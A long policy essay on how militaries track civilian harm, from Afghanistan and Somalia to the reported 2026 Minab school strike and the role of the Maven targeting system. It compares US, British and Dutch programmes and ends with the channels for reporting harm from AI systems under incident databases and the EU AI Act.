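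The order of events suggests that tracking did not start the improvement. The cell had enough data to look for trends only by late 2009, after both McKiernan and McChrystal had issued their first directives. Those directives followed notorious air strikes at Azizabad and then at Granai in May 2009, and commanders could see from the strikes themselves that bombing villages killed civilians. The data were probably more useful afterwards, for noticing problems that no single disaster had exposed (such as checkpoint shootings) and for showing commanders whether units were following the orders.

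Tracking also gave commanders a military reason for restraint. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and two other researchers used the force's own records for 2009 and early 2010 to estimate what happened after coalition troops harmed civilians. In an average-sized district, an average incident, with two civilian casualties, led to about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks. This was evidence that restraint could make troops safer, although some officers had argued that it put them in danger.

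The records were useful, though far from complete. In 2011 the journal *Science* published the force's count of 2,537 civilian deaths caused by all sides in 2009 and 2010. The UN counted 5,189 for the same two years. A record that misses half the deaths can still show the main causes, provided the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. It will mislead if it systematically omits one kind of harm, such as deaths inside buildings.

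Later events suggest that tracking should not get too much credit for the earlier success. The NATO headquarters in Kabul still had a civilian casualty team after 2014, but Washington eased its limits on air strikes in 2017, and US aircraft released more than five times as many weapons in 2019 as in 2016. Civilian deaths from air attacks, including those by the Afghan air force, rose from 250 in 2016 to 700 in 2019. Restrictive orders probably account for most of the earlier success, and tracking helped commanders target and enforce those orders, though nobody has measured how much it added.

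### The African Union's cell in Somalia

The African Union force in Somalia had a harder task, with troops from several countries and much less money, and its tracking has achieved less. According to Bijl, artillery and other indirect fire from all sides harmed civilians, and the African Union force also caused considerable civilian casualties through road accidents and shootings by troops protecting themselves. Concern about artillery in populated areas eventually led the force to adopt a new policy on indirect fire and revise its rules of engagement.

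Bijl does not credit the tracking cell with these changes. The changes may not have required one, since anyone in Mogadishu could see what shelling did. A cell has more to contribute on harms like road accidents, which kill a few people at a time and rarely cause an outcry. The force gave civilians more ways to report harm than the Americans did, including by telephone and in person, and it occasionally made amends. But because follow-up was rare, staff had few chances to ask people how the harm had happened.

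### The school in the target database

The US military reportedly had the information it needed years before the deadly missile strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, while images from three years later showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

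The fullest account of what went wrong inside the military comes from Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who relied mostly on unnamed sources. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026) is a Russian translation of her June article, though it wrongly credits The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the version that ran in the Los Angeles Times. According to Manson's sources, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets in Iran noticed that a site listed as a naval base now contained a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool, in 2019 by one source's account. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several more times over the following years without correcting its entry.

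Two other news organisations published similar accounts. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, and that the discovery was "not sufficiently made known" to other staffs and agencies. The three accounts support each other, although the organisations may have spoken to some of the same people.

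The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people update it by hand. At least two of the systems in which analysts record what they see in images have never fed into it. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but that project is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

There were signs before Minab that entries were out of date. In the mid-2010s, according to a former senior intelligence official, some information on targets in places such as Syria was 10 to 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. From 2017, intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand old targets in North Korea. The military therefore knew the cause and that it recurred, but it updated the entries for whichever country seemed likely to be next without changing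 the system that let them go out of date. An AI company could do something similar if it fixed individual complaints in a customer-support system that the engineers who choose its training data never open.

### Warnings before the strike

Even with the note lost, the military had other ways to catch the error. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists safeguards that American forces had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on the civilian environment, and confirming that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike. The military also kept a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former official who worked on civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating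 it.

On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had also bypassed warnings about the age of the intelligence. The warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets, and called for old information to be verified again. In a follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen adds that two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources believed the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

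If CNN's sources are right, connecting the two databases might not have been enough. With the analyst's note, commanders would have known that this building was a school. The warnings covered only the age of the information, but that was a good reason to look at a recent picture. Military doctrine also provides for optional "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting this one.

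Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the military's Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. That makes the choice at the start of the war look less like one commander's carelessness. Updating thousands of entries for North Korea had taken more than a year. Central Command didn't have time to do the same for Iran, and probably didn't have enough trained people, but it could still have struck fewer targets on the first day.

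### What officials have said openly

Official statements establish much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the school's destruction "correlated" with an American attack, Bloomberg reported, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that he based this on an early intelligence assessment that was almost immediately abandoned. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that anyone could ever write a conclusive report.

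The UN fact-finding mission found that American forces had aimed at the school, but that finding doesn't explain why. The people who entered the coordinates may have believed the building was part of a base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) supports that explanation. People familiar with the strike told the newspaper that the building was on the list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site.

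The United States has never officially published its best-known finding. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran, according to officials and others who knew its preliminary conclusions. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited two people briefed on the same investigation, who said that Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

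Pentagon officials say they gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April. By 22 September, nearly seven months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published it. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

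An inquiry can improve later operations without being public if the people who plan strikes can read it. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing those involved, although other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the findings. This would be an extreme case of the secrecy that McNerney and colleagues found in older investigations.

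The military also left out a routine review. Battle damage assessment has three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the strike, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance and attributed it to "damage control". A year earlier, the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump, and the agency's director later lost his job.

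A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said the outside inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together because the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. The official also said Central Command had held the findings since April because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Independence does matter here, because the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been reviewing a mistake that began with its own data. But that doesn't explain why planners should have to wait for the lessons, when Central Command could have told them within days to check the age of their imagery.

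### The role of Maven

Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff find and prioritise targets. It included Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. A natural question was whether it had suggested the school.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the human analysts who build target lists. They think people overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school that AI would have been unlikely to miss. Just Security describes reports that the military inquiry was considering human error, an AI-assisted system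 or both, although officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. But *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian news article on Bloomberg's later reporting, lists the AI system Maven among the causes, alongside old data and satellite images.

These accounts are largely compatible. The school's entry was wrong long before the war, and if the reporting about 2019 is accurate, human analysts had several chances to correct it. Software that relies on the official database will repeat its mistakes, and can make them more dangerous by helping a command strike far more places in a day than its staff can check. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. If comparing each target with a recent image took 30 minutes, checking them all would take one analyst 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, while fifty analysts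 could finish in under a week.

None of this establishes that Maven proposed the school or moved it up the list. To find out, investigators would need the system's logs, including what it displayed about the building, whether it showed a warning about old data, and who approved the target. Claims that AI was or wasn't to blame will be hard to test until the military releases that information.

### Changes at Central Command

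Some changes came without a published inquiry. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

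These measures fit the reported causes well. Public information could have revealed the school, and a stricter review would make it harder to ignore a warning about old data. The measures also suggest that Maven could not do these checks adequately in February, which weakens the argument that AI would have caught the mistake.

Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the official database, and Pentagon officials stress that the software does not select or remove targets by itself. An analyst who sees Maven's warning must therefore get somebody to change the entry, or the same building may come up again in another planning system. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause deadly errors.

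Central Command could test the new system before another school is hit. It could draw targets at random, have independent analysts check each one with fresh imagery and local sources, and count the misclassified ones. The sample would have to be large, because even if analysts checked 300 targets and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Among 3,000 targets, that would be 30 misclassified targets. The command could also enter known schools and clinics into a test version of the database as military sites and see how many of them Maven flags.

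### A map of civilian life

Before the war, the military had begun to put information about civilians into Maven. In the year to September 2025, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a "civilian environment layer" for the shared digital maps that commanders use to follow operations. The layer built on experiments by the Army's civil affairs staff, who deal with local populations. According to the Department of War, it can support targeting, intelligence and planning as well as civil affairs. The centre sent a targeting specialist to two Army exercises to make the layer work with NATO partners' systems, and another specialist adapted it for the headquarters of major commands that had recently started using Maven.

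Putting such information in Maven is sensible because a planner already working there could see a school next to the proposed target, whereas a separate map of schools and hospitals is easy to overlook. But the layer helps only if it includes the school and the command uses it. The department's annual report covers a period that ended five months before the Minab strike and does not establish whether Central Command was using the layer for Iran.

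The centre also built a prototype AI assistant to help staff analyse data about civilians during operations. It added reference material on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used, and worked with a company to connect the assistant to Maven. In a pilot during the XVIII Airborne Corps' 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, civil affairs staff using the assistant needed 97 percent less time to validate information about the civilian environment. Representatives of three other Army corps then asked for access to improved versions.

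A 97 percent cut would reduce a 10-hour task to 18 minutes, which could matter a lot to a command with thousands of old entries to check. But the department does not report how long the task originally took, how many items the staff validated or how many they got wrong. The time saved would matter little if the assistant confirmed that a school was a naval base. The result is also not evidence that AI can assess civilian harm 33 times faster, because the staff were checking information about civilians' surroundings, such as where people live and what buildings they use, rather than assessing reports that a strike had killed someone.

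Finding recurring causes also requires a common record of past harm that staff can search across commands. The Pentagon was working on one, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Data Management Platform, but the project ended in 2025 when the department changed its priorities. The centre then began looking for a temporary substitute among the software the department already had. It still studied the spring 2025 campaign in Yemen, interviewing staff from Central Command and Special Operations Command about what they had learned. It circulated a classified report by the end of September, five months before the war with Iran began.

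## Who controls the tracking and who can end it

The shared database that the Pentagon abandoned in 2025 was part of a much larger plan, most of which stalled that year. Militaries usually pay for their own civilian harm tracking, so the people whose mistakes it reveals can stop it. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands have recently diverged on civilian harm tracking, and their differences offer some evidence about what keeps it working.

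### The American action plan

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the plan in January 2022 and published it that August. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions. Besides the planned database, it created a steering committee of senior officials, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and dedicated staff in the commands. Officials had a demanding schedule, with five weeks for the first 26 actions, another year for the next 73, and until the end of September 2025 for the rest.

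By that deadline the department had not fully met any of its objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), its internal watchdog. An objective was complete only if every organisation assigned to it had finished every action. It was "mostly complete" if more than half of its actions were at least mostly complete, and an action was mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or were on track. If every action involved the same number of organisations, an objective could therefore be rated mostly complete with just over a quarter of its work finished or on track. For February 2025, the inspector general's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete, but the appendix lists six and five.

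Some of the problems predated any cuts. Fourteen organisations had difficulty hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and some of its answers were vague, such as "combatant commands". People who tested the database found it unusable, although the inspector general also describes it as on track for first use in October 2025. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that some officials didn't know what would count as improvement. It recommended setting performance goals, but the department disagreed.

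Even so, the cuts made a large difference. In February 2025 the inspector general thought 10 of the 133 actions might miss the deadline. By July all 11 objectives were at risk because organisations had stopped working on them.

Proposals from senior officials were enough to halt the work before anyone announced a final decision. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the centre or greatly reducing it, and the Army also wanted to abolish the plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the programme's money and jobs. One command had already largely got rid of its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025, and an official at another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped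 funding the database. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals in April 2026, and no official had needed to defend one in public.

### What the law preserved

The centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. This is a reduction of more than three-quarters, though the Department of War describes it as about two-thirds. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre still had nine staff in July 2026.

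Congress had required some parts of the system by law, while others came from the action plan.

| Part of the system | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report on civilian casualties | Law | The department published it for 2025 |
| Department-wide civilian casualty policy | Law | Still in force, but under review |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Law | Shrank from about 40 staff to 9 |
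| Steering committee | Action plan | Stopped meeting after December 2024 |
| Shared database | Action plan | Lost its funding before first use |
| Dedicated staff in the commands | Action plan | Many left or moved, though some commands kept a few |

Everything in the table that the law requires still exists. The request to repeal the law on the centre also suggests that officials saw it as an obstacle. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments until the cuts, told Turse that the leadership kept "a thread of the program" mainly so it could say it was following the law. Bryant lost his job and may judge the leadership harshly, but two serving officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

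Cost is another possible explanation, because the parts that survived intact are cheap. The department estimates it spent about $2,450 on the centre's annual report, while a database and dozens of specialists cost far more. Some commanders also kept part of their civilian harm staff, which they could do on their own authority.

The law did much less to protect the work. The department had designed the database to help with three of the nine purposes Congress gave the centre, and Congress also requires a policy with uniform processes for recording data. Neither requirement saved the database. The centre continued some useful work with fewer people. In June 2025 it ran a week-long course to certify staff for assessment cells, and it put guidance and training material from across the department into an online library. That material would make the programme easier to rebuild. Legal mandates therefore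 seem more useful for explaining which offices survived than what those offices can still do.

### Reasons and replies

Officials have said little about why they made the cuts. The Department of War attributes them to a "realignment of priorities and resources". Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote in December 2025 that the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* describes a new emphasis in Washington on "lethality", speed and scale.

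The plan's poor administration would have been a better argument, but the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, denied that there was a problem. It asked the DoD Inspector General to delete several criticisms of the steering committee and said that its staff had checked the commands' progress reports. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. Pentagon policy officials had also refused to let the inspector general's team observe a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress, partly because, they said, the tool's data were wrong.

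Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands told the inspector general that the cuts reduced readiness. When forces misidentify a target, they waste munitions, and staff must deal with the consequences instead of their usual work. The officials also expected more civilian casualties, damaged alliances, longer conflicts and more material for enemy propaganda. These are professional judgements, and the inspector general did not measure the effects. But they concern military effectiveness, so a leadership that cares about lethality has reason to take them seriously.

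The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff work with the centre to give the commands sample guidance and training, and that the policy office write a plan for complying with the laws on the centre and on civilian casualty policy. Officials "partially agreed" with both recommendations. The Joint Staff said that it already shared such material and could not safely speed up its process for learning lessons. Colby saw no need for a compliance plan, because the department had appointed the senior official that the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. By that reasoning, a centre with only two full-time employees might also comply. The inspector general objected that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, and warned that the department might not comply with Instruction 3000.17, the policy it wrote to satisfy the law.

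Both recommendations were still unresolved when the inspector general published the report on 13 May 2026. Officials had received a draft the previous September. An inspector general can keep asking for a better answer but cannot order the department to hire anyone. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* reports that, in the same month, Hegseth told Congress that no country does more than the United States to minimise civilian casualties.

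### Britain

A channel can also disappear through neglect. British forces once had procedures for tracking civilian casualties, investigating them and making amends. These fell into disuse after the ground campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026). That document is the ministry's summary of an independent consultant's study. The ministry will not publish the full study, according to Ceasefire's *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response*.

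The ministry has no central register of incidents or allegations. Technical experts compare each allegation with strike records and dismiss most allegations, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating in the area. Nobody systematically records the allegations, the reasons for dismissing them or any lessons.

The ministry credits careful targeting for the small number of known cases. British forces watch a target for long periods, involve legal advisers and make cautious estimates of the likely damage. These precautions may well have saved many lives. But many of the officials the consultant interviewed also regarded the absence of credible allegations as evidence that the system worked. That reasoning is circular because, without a register or an agreed procedure for investigating, the ministry would see few credible allegations whether or not its strikes were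 killing civilians. The consultant also noticed that confidence in prevention had reduced the incentive to invest in a response.

In ten years of bombing Islamic State, Britain has acknowledged killing one civilian, in a drone strike in Syria in March 2018. Airwars asked the Ministry of Defence for the documents that assessed the harm, and the ministry refused. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information, upheld the refusal because disclosure could harm defence and international relations (ICO, 2022). Airwars appealed to a tribunal. The London Review of Books reported that an official from the part of the ministry that oversaw the strikes told the tribunal he did not know what standard of proof the military used for civilian casualties.

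The tribunal dismissed the appeal, as The Guardian reported in January 2026, and the documents stayed secret. But the judges agreed with many of Airwars' arguments. They found that the absence of any published procedure "has the potential to undermine public confidence", according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. The case also revealed that an elected minister can reject an allegation of civilian harm before the ministry publishes it, which gives the final say to someone with a political interest in the answer.

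The consultant recommended a system for tracking harm and allegations, formal investigation procedures, more use of open sources after strikes, and updated arrangements for amends. By April 2026 the ministry was preparing advice to ministers on what to do.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch system improved after a disaster and years of outside pressure. The 2015 strike on Hawija hit a bomb factory and set off explosions that killed about 80 civilians. In 2020 parliament pressed the defence ministry into setting up an independent inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, according to PAX. The ministry also agreed to tell parliament within a week of opening an investigation into civilian casualties, according to its *Investigation into suspected civilian casualties*.

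In March 2023 the ministry released the locations of almost 2,200 weapon deployments from the war against Islamic State, accurate to within 100 metres. This allowed Airwars to compare them with its archive of 2,978 incidents that sources had blamed on the coalition. It selected 61 incidents that were new to the ministry and lay within 15 km and 24 hours of a Dutch strike, according to Airwars' *Dutch MoD releases results of largest ever assessment of civilian harm allegations*. Airwars presented these as a long list for the ministry to check, because such a wide search includes coincidental matches.

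The ministry took 18 months to review the reports. Air force experts compared them with their own records, and legal, operational and policy staff assessed the results. The minister announced the outcome in a letter to parliament on 14 March 2025 (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme*, 2025). The ministry ruled out Dutch involvement in 39 cases and found too little detail to decide the other 22. None of the cases led to a full investigation.

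The Dutch ministry judged its own strikes, and outsiders can't see everything it relied on. But it published details of each case, let Airwars ask questions and promised to reopen a case if new information appeared. Outsiders can also check its answers against the strike locations. Ruling out Dutch strikes is also of some use, because the coalition had already admitted four of the 39 incidents without naming the country responsible, and the findings leave fewer countries that could be. The 22 undecided cases are less satisfying. In some of them, Airwars had the victims' names but not the exact time or place, and the ministry's review included no interviews that might have supplied them.

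The ministry did conduct interviews in a separate case from Mosul. On 22 March 2016 Dutch aircraft bombed a university building that the coalition believed was an Islamic State headquarters. In 2017 Airwars told the US military that the strike might have killed civilians. US Central Command rejected the report for lack of information, and nobody told the Netherlands about the report. The Dutch ministry opened an investigation only in 2023, after journalists reported on the strike.

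Dutch investigators went to Iraq, visited the site and spoke to relatives and witnesses. Public prosecutors travelled with them but carried out a separate inquiry. The Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament in April 2025 that the prosecutors had concluded the strike probably killed seven people, whom they presumed to be civilians, and had found no sign of a crime. In a further letter from the ministry, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (March 2026), the minister accepted that the building had not been a legitimate military target. The ministry apologised and offered compensation to the next of kin.

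The investigators found that the intelligence was seven weeks old. By the time of the strike, the fighters had apparently left and two families were moving out. Central Command still classifies the report as "non-credible", according to Just Security, even though the country that dropped the bomb has acknowledged the deaths and published its evidence.

The Dutch system still has gaps. The ministry refused to respond to two people who suffered burns while trying to rescue relatives from the building, partly because the weapon had not injured them directly. It also does not routinely search local media for reports of harm after a strike, though its investigators recommended doing so. The government apologised for Hawija in March 2025 but has refused to compensate individuals there.

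### Operator, overseer or independent group

Airwars and PAX also run the Civilian Protection Monitor, which rates governments on a five-step scale from "regressive" to "leader". In February 2025 it rated the United States an "emerging leader", the second-highest grade, according to Airwars. It has since found that the country has regressed on almost every indicator, while the Netherlands has improved and Britain remains "uncommitted". Airwars and PAX helped shape the Dutch reforms, so they are not neutral judges of them. But the British ministry acknowledges the gaps behind its low rating, and the American inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the cuts.

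Three kinds of organisation could control a channel in these cases. No single regulator oversees civilian harm in any of the three countries, so the middle column covers outside overseers, including courts, parliamentary inquiries and prosecutors. An inspector general is a borderline case, because the office belongs to the department it examines.

| | Operator | Outside overseer | Independent group |
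|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Full, if it can find them | Often good, but depends on the operator's cooperation | Only what the operator releases |
| Independence | Weak | Stronger, if the operator can't choose or dismiss it | Strong, though it may have its own agenda |
| Money | Competes with the operator's other priorities | Usually public funds | Has to raise its own |
| Power to compel change | Can act at once, but may not want to | Ranges from advice to binding orders | None beyond evidence and publicity |

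The operator's big advantage is its access to records, but a right to see those records helps little if the operator has lost them. Video of the Hawija strike turned up ten years after the event, when Sorgdrager's inquiry had already finished. The Dutch Ministry of Defence called this extremely undesirable and asked another committee to find out what had happened to the footage.

Overseers also differ in what they can order. The British tribunal could have made the ministry disclose documents, but disclosure would not have required the ministry to open a new investigation. In 2022 a Dutch court went further, ruling that the state had not adequately shown that a residential compound its forces attacked at Chora, in Afghanistan, was a military target. The state agreed to pay compensation. The burden of proof mattered because the state had the records and the victims did not.

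An independent group can achieve a lot without formal power. Airwars says its referrals account for more than 40 percent of the coalition incidents that the United States has admitted. Although a military can't close such a group, it can stop responding to it. The group's influence depends on somebody inside the military reading what it sends, and cuts to the military's staff make that less likely.

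The most durable arrangement would divide the work. The operator would search its own records, because nobody else can do it as well. An overseer with secure funding would have a legal right to inspect those records and order a review. Independent groups would keep their own archives, including reports the operator had rejected. The American experience also suggests that a law should specify the work required as well as the office responsible for it. The law could require the operator to register every allegation, explain each rejection, meet deadlines and preserve the evidence. It could also forbid officials to cut the necessary staff without the legislature's agreement.

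An AI developer could shut its complaints channel more easily than the Pentagon shrank the centre, because it would not have to put a budget proposal through Congress. If only the developer held the complaints, people outside the company might never learn what the closed channel had contained. The people harmed would be safer if an outside body received a copy of each report on the day it arrived.

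## Where non-users can report harm from AI systems

A non-user harmed by an AI system can write to the company, try to get the incident added to a public database, complain to a regulator if she lives in the European Union, or sue. No outside body receives a copy of every complaint.

The company behind an AI system is the obvious place to report harm, but few companies seem to expect reports from non-users. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly mentioned a channel for reporting problems, and eight mentioned bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find technical flaws. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mention a reporting channel. Some of these companies may have complaint forms that their frameworks leave out, but most of the channels the frameworks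 describe are for users, employees or security researchers.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database collects news stories about AI systems that have caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can suggest a story through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. The harm only has to be alleged, and the victim doesn't need to have used the system, so almost any non-user's case would qualify once someone has published something about it.

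*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counts 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of 10 March 2025. Members of the public suffered harm in 39 percent of the incidents and users in 35 percent, with some overlap. The paper uses "the public" to mean people going about ordinary life with no real way to opt out, such as pedestrians, hospital patients and victims of scams.

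Two other collections work in a similar way. AIAAIC, an independent repository, also takes suggestions from the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the world's news. All three depend on journalists, and AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". Harms that stay private are therefore missing from them, however serious.

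Recording an incident in a database rarely produces an answer from the company involved. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, covering 48 of the database's 962 incidents (5 percent). (The paper once gives the number of reports as 64, but its percentages fit 163.) Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest included victims' comments, politicians' calls for new laws, and quotations that journalists had got from spokespeople. The five statements cover at most five incidents, or about one in 200. The true share may be higher, because editors can miss a statement that no news story picked up.

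One of the five statements concerned a non-user. A security robot patrolling a shopping centre collided with a 16-month-old boy, and its maker published a "field incident report". Richards and colleagues thought none of the official responses explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

These databases are closer to Iraq Body Count, which works mainly from published reports, than to Airwars, whose researchers search local social media for every source on a strike. The AI Incident Database has about five reports per incident, almost all in English. One prolific contributor, who spoke to Richards and colleagues, stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Airwars also grades how well its sources support each claim. The AI Incident Database has an optional classification that separates known technical causes from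 possible ones, but only 188 of more than 750 incidents had it when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

More staff would improve coverage but would not make companies take part. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. Eight had reporting systems besides independent databases. Wei and Heim argue that a database needs support from industry and government to do much for safety, and that the AI databases lack it. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

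### What European law requires now

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report any serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

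The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The Article 73 process covers most of the steps from a report to a change in practice, but the person harmed can't file the report, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to answer her. The deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never hears from non-users will have little to report.

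For now, Article 73 probably has no practical effect. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, kept the article's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months. Until then, a duty on "providers of high-risk AI systems" seems to apply to nobody, though a regulator might argue that companies on the list should already be reporting. The Commission published a draft form and guidance in September 2025, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*,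 when it still expected the duty to start the following August.

Since August 2025, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have had a different duty under Article 55. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is also true of an American finding of civilian harm. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, the part of the Commission's template about who was affected focuses narrowly on users. After a scandal like Grok's, a developer could complete the template and still give little idea of how many people were in the pictures.

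### Complaints by anyone

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be a user or the victim. This right has applied since 2 August 2026.

Where to complain depends on who built the system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Grok is in the first group because xAI developed both the chatbot and its model. A job applicant with a complaint about a recruitment tool that a small firm built on another company's model would go to a national authority instead, but may not know whose model the tool uses.

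The AI Office has an online form for such complaints, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the complainant must name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail, and the office may pass the complaint to a national authority. Member states had to name their contact points by August 2025, but the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

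Unlike a report to a database, an Article 85 complaint could lead the AI Office to use its legal powers. The office may do so without first opening a formal investigation. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and keep the relevant data. Groups that monitor civilian harm have no such powers over a military's strike records. If the office finds a breach, it can impose a fine and order the company to fix it.

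The authority decides whether to act on a complaint. It must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to an investigation or a reply. The Commission's form also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents. Companies that build products on those models have a separate complaint channel, but a member of the public who thinks a developer has concealed a serious incident can't use that channel or the form.

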